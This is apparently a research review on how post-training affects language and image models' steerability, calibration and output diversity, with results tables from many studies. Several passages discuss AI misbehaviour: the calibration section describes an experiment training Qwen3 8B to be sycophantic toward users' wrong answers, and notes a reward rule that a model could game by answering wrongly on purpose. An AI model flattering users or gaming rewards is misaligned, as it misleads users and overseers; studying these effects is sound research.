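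Real models do about as badly as this. On requests to change three of the four attributes, Llama 3.3 70B had a median orthogonality of 0.72. Larger models generally came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects hardly improved. Llama 3.3 also did worse when asked to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions (an error of 0.535) than in the same direction (0.404). Telling a model not to change anything else didn't eliminate the side effects. Chang and colleagues didn't test base models in this comparison, so the side effects may have been there before post-training.

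A later experiment used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to reduce the steering error itself, which does isolate a reward step. The task was easier because the model had to control only difficulty and formality, and usually had to change only one of them.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
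| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Reward fine-tuning made this model much easier to steer because the reward measured steering. The last two rows show that when the reward covered only one kind of error, the other became worse. A model can avoid side effects by changing very little. Before training, Llama returned the original text unchanged for 13% of requests, but it stopped doing so after training with a reward that covered both kinds of error.

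Chang and colleagues also credit the training with separating difficulty from formality. Average orthogonality went from 0.330 before training to 0.317 after for requests to move the two in opposite directions, and from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests to move them together. The gap closed mostly because side effects increased on the second, easier kind of request, so this is weak evidence that the model learned to control the two separately.

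### Steering from inside the network

Researchers can also steer a model without changing the prompt. Activation steering changes the model's activations while it generates text, usually by adding a vector to them. One common method takes the average difference between the activations for texts that have a property and texts that lack it, then adds that difference to the model's activations at each new token.

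In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tried to insert 60 concepts, such as the color red, into replies to neutral prompts like "Tell a story". A larger language model scored the replies for presence of the concept, fluency and fit to the prompt. Activation steering was far less effective on the instruction-tuned models. When it inserted the concept, the text usually became less fluent and often repetitive. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked well, although prompting was weaker at removing toxic language.

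This is another comparison of whole pipelines, and it doesn't show what the resistance consists of. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) observed a literal form of resistance, in which a model steered off topic writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of cases and smaller models did it less often, so it is probably too rare to explain the results of Macocco and colleagues.

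Better methods can overcome at least some of the resistance. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies the strength of the intervention from one activation to the next, imitating what a prompt does inside the network. Its best version beat prompting on all three instruction-tuned models in its main comparison of character traits. Results also depend on what is being steered. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), activation steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 that Llama 3.1 8B achieved with prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting.

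Specific requests are harder than broad ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested requests at three levels of detail. On an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the simplest activation steering method's score fell from 1.67 at the broadest level to 0.05 at the most specific, and the best method's fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Activation steering could match prompting for broad requests but fell well behind as requests became more detailed.

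Some steering vectors are more useful when they are computed from a post-trained model. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) found that vectors computed from an instruction-tuned model could steer its base model better than the base model's own vectors did. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found a similar transfer in three base models, using vectors that represent a written instruction. Post-training may therefore strengthen a model's internal representation of instructions while making its output harder to shift with a vector for an arbitrary concept.

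Results from four models may not generalize. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many models showed no improvement and some got worse. Instruction-tuned models plausibly resist the common activation steering methods, but this claim needs testing on more model families.

### Which kinds of steering get worse?

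Post-training most clearly improves steering when the user can name the target and needs only one output that meets it. DPO itself seems to help here, though the output becomes less varied. Steering tends to get worse when the model must infer an unusual target from examples, and worse still when many outputs together must match a spread of opinions. The evidence for both declines comes from whole post-training pipelines, so reward fine-tuning may be only part of the cause.

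The usual training objective gives some reason to expect this pattern. A person or program scoring an answer can check whether it follows a written instruction, so following the instruction can raise the score. But each score applies to a single answer. If 30% of a group hold a view, one answer can't show whether the model expresses that view 30% of the time.

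## Do tuned language models still know how likely they are to be right?

Calibration can only be measured over many answers. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence may be the one in ten that a well-calibrated model is expected to miss. Training that scores each answer only for correctness therefore does not directly reward a model for staying calibrated.

Most measurements show that post-trained models are overconfident, but the degree depends heavily on how the confidence estimate is obtained. Some kinds of estimate are already poor in base models.

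### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, often into ten groups of equal width. For each group, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so

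ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

A model's confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. The model in the example is right 67% of the time. If it reported 67% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Many papers therefore add AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model's AUROC is 0.61, whereas reporting 67% every time would give 0.5, the same as chance.

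ECE can also fall just because a model becomes more accurate. If a model reports 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE equals its error rate, so answering more questions correctly lowers its ECE even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The confidence itself can come from three places:

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test.
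- Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "90%" or "very high".
- Agreement is the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning as the most common one.

The confidence a model states can differ from how often it gives the same answer to a question. A model might answer "Paris" in 50 samples out of 50 and still write that it is 60% sure.

### Before and after post-training

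The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which found that the pretrained model was well calibrated but the model tuned with RLHF was not. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit that report with the first observation of the effect.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives each model's ECE, with the post-trained versions running in their normal chat format.

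| Model | Token probability: base | Token probability: post-trained | Stated percentage: base | Stated percentage: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

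Post-training made every model worse on both measures, although it raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The chat format had only a small effect on token probabilities. Without it, post-training raised the ECE by an average of 0.13, and the format added another 0.03. These comparisons cover whole post-training pipelines, so they don't show how much of the decline comes from the reward step.

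The base models' stated percentages were already poor. The test was harsh on models that are confident in whatever option they see, because they had to state their confidence in each of the four options in turn, and three are always wrong. Still, these models couldn't state their confidence well before post-training, so post-training can't have destroyed that ability.

A model's overconfidence depends partly on who seems to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in the model's own turn of the conversation, its stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages by an average of 0.18. This requires no retraining and does not reduce accuracy, because the answer is already fixed when the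 program asks for the model's confidence.

Base models do much better when confidence is measured by how often their answers agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question from Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models and used a program to group answers with the same meaning. Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained versions were overconfident.

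One comparison isolates a reward step, DPO, by testing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose 70% of a base model's samples agree on an answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict real text better by shifting some probability away from that answer, and pretraining should find an improvement that simple. Training to raise a reward doesn't create the same pressure. The argument only works if the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing, which it usually can't when it has to reason step by step. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were badly calibrated, but they were underconfident.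 Their most common answer was almost always right, yet it made up only a modest share of the samples.

### Sharpened probabilities

Xiao and colleagues studied four models tuned on human preferences and found expected calibration errors between 0.14 and 0.20 on multiple-choice questions. They call the problem universal, but they chose these models for their notably poor calibration and left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent.

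Their explanation is that preference training turns a modest majority preference into a near-certain choice, as the tilt predicts when the KL penalty is weak. They argue that this effect carries over to test questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the related point that nothing in the DPO loss keeps the probability of an answer in line with how often it is correct.

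The standard remedy is temperature scaling. A language model computes a raw score z for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number T first:

pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. Developers choose T by minimizing the ECE on a set of questions with known answers. Suppose the 100 answers in the earlier example came from questions with two options each. A T of 2.68 lowers the 95% confidence to 75%, which matches that group's accuracy, and the 60% confidence to about 54%, close to that group's accuracy of 55%. The ECE drops from 0.14 to about 0.005.

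Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. If training had raised every option's probability to the same power, a single T would undo the damage exactly. Real models improve less than that. It also can't correct a percentage that the model writes in its answer, because temperature scaling acts on the scores behind the tokens.

Xiao and colleagues compared it with "calibration-aware fine-tuning", their name for training the tuned model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. Despite the name, the basic version has no calibration term, because adding one made little difference.

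| Model | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

(The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its own description mentions only fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared, so this row says little about rewards.)

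Fine-tuning gave better calibration on these questions and slightly raised accuracy. The advantage was less consistent on a separate science test, where temperature scaling did better for Vicuna and about equally well for Tülu. The fine-tuned models' open-ended answers, as rated by GPT-4, stayed roughly as good as before.

A second version also trains on the text of the questions. It raised accuracy on the first set of questions by 17 to 23 points. In this version, a calibration term did matter. With a weight of 1 on that term, Tülu reached 83% accuracy and an ECE of 0.09. A weight of 1.8 lowered the ECE to 0.02 but also lowered accuracy to 44%. Training on the calibration term alone produced an almost perfect ECE but only 25% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

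### Rewards for sounding sure

Overconfidence can also come from the reward model. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models used in RLHF often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. The tilt would amplify this bias like any other error in the score.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested an extreme case by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with users even when they are wrong. Each training prompt contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Expressing certainty earned up to 0.5 more.

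After reward fine-tuning, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only slightly, from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). A control model with ordinary fine-tuning on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099. The experiment isolates the reward step, but it doesn't show the collapse named in the paper's title.

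Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts beforehand. The test may also have missed an effect, because the reward concerned how the model responds to a user who has made a mistake, while the test measured token probabilities on plain questions. Stated confidence might have changed much more.

Sahoo then recalibrated all the models with matrix scaling, which is more flexible than temperature scaling and can change which option a model ranks highest. This cut the sycophantic model's ECE to 0.042 and raised its accuracy by 3 points. The evidence that sycophancy had a lasting effect is very weak. Sahoo bases that claim on the small gap between 0.042 and the control model's 0.037, but the original model, which had no sycophancy training, ended up at 0.060.

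### When only correctness counts

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. If a mistake scored −1 and abstaining still scored 0, a guess with probability p of being right would average 2p − 1, and abstaining would be better whenever p was below 50%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks have the same flaw, which gives developers another reason to train models that always guess.

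This explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence, because a model that guessed and wrote "10% sure" beside its answer would get the same reward.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the reward itself sharpens the model's probabilities. Their claim that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single response is too strong, because Lochab and colleagues proved that any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. A weaker version of the argument is still enough to explain how a model could become overconfident. Training keeps pushing the model until it always answers the training questions correctly, so near-certainty on those questions is justified. The model is overconfident if it is equally certain on new questions that it gets wrong.

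They found that as Qwen3 8B learned mathematics with GRPO, the group-based algorithm behind Flow-GRPO, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Two other papers, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), measured calibration before and after the same kind of training. All three papers isolate the reward step, although Qwen3 8B had already been through post-training.

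| Study, model and test | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | Token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Same model and test | Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B base, trained task | Stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Same model, six other tasks | Stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
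| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | Stated | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Same starting model, trained and tested on code | Stated | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) fell in every test on the kind of task the model had trained on. Much of the fall comes from higher accuracy, so it may not contradict the idea that this training harms calibration. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the trained model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate and its AUROC is exactly at chance, as they would be if the model stated 100% confidence every time. On other tasks, its accuracy barely changed and its ECE rose.

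Ma and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by counting only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. On this measure, the overconfidence of token probabilities rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But their printed formula cannot give a figure larger than the ECE, which was 0.248, so they must have calculated it another way. The decline in AUROC is firmer evidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as GRPO raised accuracy.

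Fan and colleagues found the opposite, despite using the same starting model and mathematics training set as Ma and colleagues. Stated confidence evidently depends heavily on details such as prompt wording. Training on correctness alone doesn't reliably produce useful confidence, but it doesn't always make confidence less useful.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The most direct remedy is to include confidence in the reward. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

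p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p.

Damani and colleagues use this in a method called RLCR, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. If the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so choosing an answer that is more likely to be right always raises the expected reward.

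Some proper rules are unsafe to add in this way. With the logarithmic score, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get 0.

Ma and colleagues think accuracy and calibration should not be combined in one reward. In an overconfident model, right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so an update that makes right answers more common also raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO, splits each response into a part with the reasoning and answer and a part with the confidence, and trains each on its own reward. The target for the confidence part combines whether that answer was right with the share of right answers in the whole group the model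 generated for the question.

The table compares accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence after training with each reward.

| Test | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trained task | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 | |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 | |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
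| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 72.2%, 0.22 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1%, 0.18 | 55.3%, 0.08 | 57.6%, 0.15 |

RLCR improved calibration in every comparison but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.8 points. The drop looks larger in the study by Ma and colleagues if the baseline is the correctness-only model answering without a stated confidence, which scored 60.4%. The calibration gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks. On the six tasks outside its training, the model of Damani and colleagues had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training, and slightly higher accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR gave the best calibration in mathematics, but accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

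DCPO reduced accuracy little or not at all, but its calibration gain in mathematics disappeared when Fan and colleagues repeated the test over three training runs. Its reward may be part of the reason. The proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but the reward uses the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the target, which is not proper. If the model is right 70% of the time on a question and the two targets have equal weight, the blended target is 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. The model then minimizes its average error by always giving a confidence of 85%.

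Even a proper scoring rule can fail to produce calibrated predictions if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using the logarithmic score of each prediction as the reward. GRPO produced an expected calibration error of 0.29, while three other algorithms stayed at or below 0.04 with almost the same accuracy. One of the three was GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation.

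Dividing by the standard deviation can favor overconfident predictions. Suppose an effect has a true probability of 80% and a group contains two predictions, 80% and 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.12 higher if the effect occurs and 0.69 lower if it doesn't, so the 80% prediction scores higher on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, and the 90% prediction then has the higher average because it scores higher four times in five. Removing the division doesn't reduce accuracy here. This bias may be smaller when a model rates its own answers, since the answers in a group then don't all share one outcome.

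Long answers are harder to calibrate because they contain many claims. According to *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a Brier reward gives a weak signal for long answers, since two sampled answers differ more in what they claim than in how well calibrated their confidence is. The paper instead uses DPO on pairs of answers that make the same claims, one with better confidence figures than the other. So DPO can also teach calibration if the paired answers differ in calibration.

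Another weakness of stated confidence is that models use only a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends fine-tuning a model to use a wider range before reinforcement learning starts, so that the algorithm has different values to compare. Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, avoids written numbers. It reserves two tokens for "high" and "low" and uses the relative probability of "high" as the confidence. It trains that value directly with a squared error and trains the answer with a separate reward. In their tests, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration in both mathematics and code.

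This matters to anyone who sets a confidence threshold, like the operator of the program that reads dates from invoices. After ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics, stated confidence allowed 21 possible thresholds, and CREDO allowed 372. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, CREDO got 98.6% right and the ordinary model 92.7%. On code, DCPO gave its highest confidence value to about half of its answers, so no threshold could pick out the best tenth.

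## Which part of training decides whether control is lost?

Before releasing a language model, developers train it on new examples, use several algorithms to change its weights, and score some kinds of output higher than others. Comparing the released model with its base model can't show which of these made it harder to control. Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved between training stages, can help narrow down the cause. But most studies of checkpoints measure diversity, and a model can lose diversity while still doing what the user asks.

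### The early case against RLHF

Researchers suspected early on that RLHF caused the loss of control. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with RLHF. To isolate the effect of RLHF, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the model before and after that step. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, although a measure of logical contradiction between them barely changed.

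Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This matters more for control, because changing the input did less to change the output. The reward model alone doesn't explain this. When Kirk and colleagues had the supervised model write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model only to pick the best, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as those the supervised model wrote without this selection. RLHF did produce better summaries than supervised fine-tuning, as judged by GPT-4, even of news articles, which the training data didn't include.

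Both supervised and reward-based fine-tuning change diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the two have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and complete outputs.

### Diversity lost at each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of output diversity across 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a language model with public weights and training data. They used 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values, and drew 16 outputs for each prompt. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs of vectors that represent the outputs' meanings.

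The checkpoints belong to three lines of models: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think was trained on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without step-by-step reasoning. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

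The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity before any reward training began. DPO removed almost six times as much diversity from Instruct as from Think. Some large effects of reward training are not visible in the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct.

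### The case for blaming the data

Think and Instruct went through the same training stages in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute their different patterns of losses mainly to the data. Think learned to imitate two teachers with similar habits, whose answers covered a narrow range. Its own answers became equally narrow, which left DPO little variety to remove. Instruct's broader data preserved more variety, and DPO then removed much of it.

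The Think checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's supervised training started from that checkpoint and raised diversity to 62%, so supervised fine-tuning can restore diversity as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether Think's low diversity came from reasoning before it answers. Suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 8% to 32% on the six tests with checkable answers, but diversity didn't recover.

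This is still an association between data and diversity. Besides the number of teachers, the two lines differ in that Instruct's data left out the reasoning, added examples of calling software functions and used different preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery might partly reflect a second round of supervised training, whatever its content. They say that the data and where the loss occurs "co-vary", and leave experiments that change the data directly to future work.

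The two lines also kept similar shares of their original diversity, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up.

RL-Zero's 93% may partly reflect how little the training changed these models, which makes it weaker evidence that reward training preserves variety. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%, while Instruct solved 80% and Think 93%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a required format, RL-Zero scored 49% and Think 79%, so the models with the most varied outputs were much worse at following explicit requests.

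The data explanation could also account for the results of Kirk and colleagues. Their summarization model had been trained to imitate summaries by many Reddit users, so RLHF had plenty of variety to remove. In initial tests on instruction-following models trained to imitate a single OpenAI model, RLHF did not meaningfully change diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspected instead that their diversity measures suited only short outputs.

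### Less variety or fewer mistakes?

Some of the lost variety may not be worth keeping. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that post-training mostly removes poor answers and combines the good ones. It compares the base version of Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat on questions that have several defensible answers, either because they are controversial or ask for open-ended advice. Llama 2 Chat had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward step.

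On the controversial questions, the overlap in vocabulary between a model's answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after post-training. But the average answer also grew from 37 words to 412. The base model usually answered yes or no, with different samples taking different sides, while the chat model usually presented both sides in one answer. Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

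They then checked whether the chat model's answers left out useful information. For the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers containing something the chat model's answer lacked were usually unhelpful. This supports their argument, though GPT-4 is also post-trained, so its ratings may favor the kind of answer the chat model gives.

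A balanced answer suits someone who wants to understand a dispute, but it is no use for simulating a hundred voters, because none of the simulated voters would take a side. Lake and colleagues didn't test whether users could still get a one-sided answer by asking for it.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to measure how much of the lost diversity comes from the model making fewer mistakes. They calculated diversity among all of a model's outputs and again among only the correct ones. Suppose diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 among all outputs, and from 0.20 to 0.10 among the correct ones. The total drop is 0.20, but the drop among correct outputs is only 0.10, so half of the loss is narrowing among correct answers. The other half comes from losing mistakes that had added variety.

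| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Under 10% |

(The calculation needs at least two correct outputs for a prompt, so it leaves out prompts that a model nearly always gets wrong.)

Lake and colleagues' argument therefore fits the HumanEval results well but not the IFEval results. The IFEval result is the most relevant to control, because an instruction about format leaves most of the content open. Post-trained models obeyed such instructions more often than RL-Zero did, but produced much the same content each time. The split can't show which outputs users would have wanted, and it doesn't cover stories or contested questions, where no program can mark an answer as correct. On the PRISM dataset's questions about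 contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity.

### Training on one side of an argument

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model less controllable, even without a reward. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained models to favor one side, then told them which side to answer from. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for each side.

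The models were highly steerable at the start. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 was steerable on almost none of the test questions. DPO also reduced steerability in GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF reduced it in Llama 3.1. When the models answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options, their ability to argue for the other side lasted longer, but it still declined with further training.

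Most deployed models don't learn from such one-sided data, so the size of the loss doesn't show how ordinary post-training affects control. But three different methods caused the same kind of damage when used to teach the same narrow lesson, while DPO on more general preferences made Tülu 2 easier to steer towards a named opinion. The choice of algorithm therefore doesn't determine whether control is lost.

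Training on broader data restored most of the lost control. Dierking and colleagues gave the trained Llama models more supervised fine-tuning, this time on questions about which answer expressed a particular view, with both sides represented. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their new default. The new questions were worded much like the steering prompts, which may explain part of the gain.

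### Rewarding obedience

Reward training can improve control when the reward measures whether the output matches the request. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) trained the image generator SD3.5M with automatic checks for objects, counts, colors and positions. A separate run rewarded correct lettering on signs. Both runs isolate the reward step and include a KL penalty.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
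| GenEval (objects and their arrangement), overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, relative position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, giving each object its own color | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Lettering | 0.59 | 0.92 |

These are large gains in control. Someone who asks for a bench to the left of a bear will now almost always get one. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* reports that later methods score slightly higher, up to 0.97 on GenEval and 0.95 on lettering.

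The test prompts came from the same templates as the training prompts, however, and the reward used the same kind of check as the test, so Liu and colleagues also tested the model on less familiar requests. After training on 60 kinds of object, its score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Training with two to four objects also improved its accuracy when asked to draw five or six, from 13% to a still low 48%.

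On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, the score for object position rose from 0.285 to 0.545. Color, shape and counting improved less, and texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724. Guo and colleagues tested requests for unattractive pictures, a task less closely related to what the reward measures. SD3.5M trained to produce the correct objects followed these requests about as often as it had before that training.

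### When the check is too narrow

In *Getting Space Right*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report another attempt to train SD3.5M with Flow-GRPO and the GenEval reward. The model's average score on three other benchmarks of how well pictures follow prompts fell from 78.4 to 51.9. They also trained the same generator with the same algorithm but other rewards. The table includes ImageReward, a general preference score that none of these runs used as its reward.

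| Reward | Average on the three benchmarks | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 78.4 | 0.74 |
| GenEval | 51.9 | −1.32 |
| SpatialReward | 77.4 | 0.45 |
| SpatialScore | 80.8 | 0.89 |
| GenEval-2 | 81.2 | 0.24 |
| SpatialCritic, with GenEval-2 prompts | 81.9 | 0.86 |
| SpatialCritic, moving from basic to complex prompts | 83.9 | 0.91 |

All of these rewards were meant to make models follow prompts more closely. Tan and colleagues blame the failure of GenEval on fixed rules that misjudge unfamiliar scenes, especially when one object partly hides another, and on prompts that combine several requirements before the model has mastered each one. Their own reward model, SpatialCritic, breaks a prompt into separate claims and checks uncertain ones with tools such as depth measurement. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026), which introduced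 SpatialScore, argues that reward models trained on human preferences can't judge complex spatial relations accurately.

Two of the runs used the same prompts but different rewards, GenEval-2 and SpatialCritic. Their benchmark averages were almost the same (81.2 and 81.9), yet ImageReward fell sharply with GenEval-2 and rose with SpatialCritic. Rewarding prompt following can therefore improve it while making pictures worse in ways the reward doesn't measure. The order of the prompts also seems to matter, since introducing them from basic to complex added another two points to the average.

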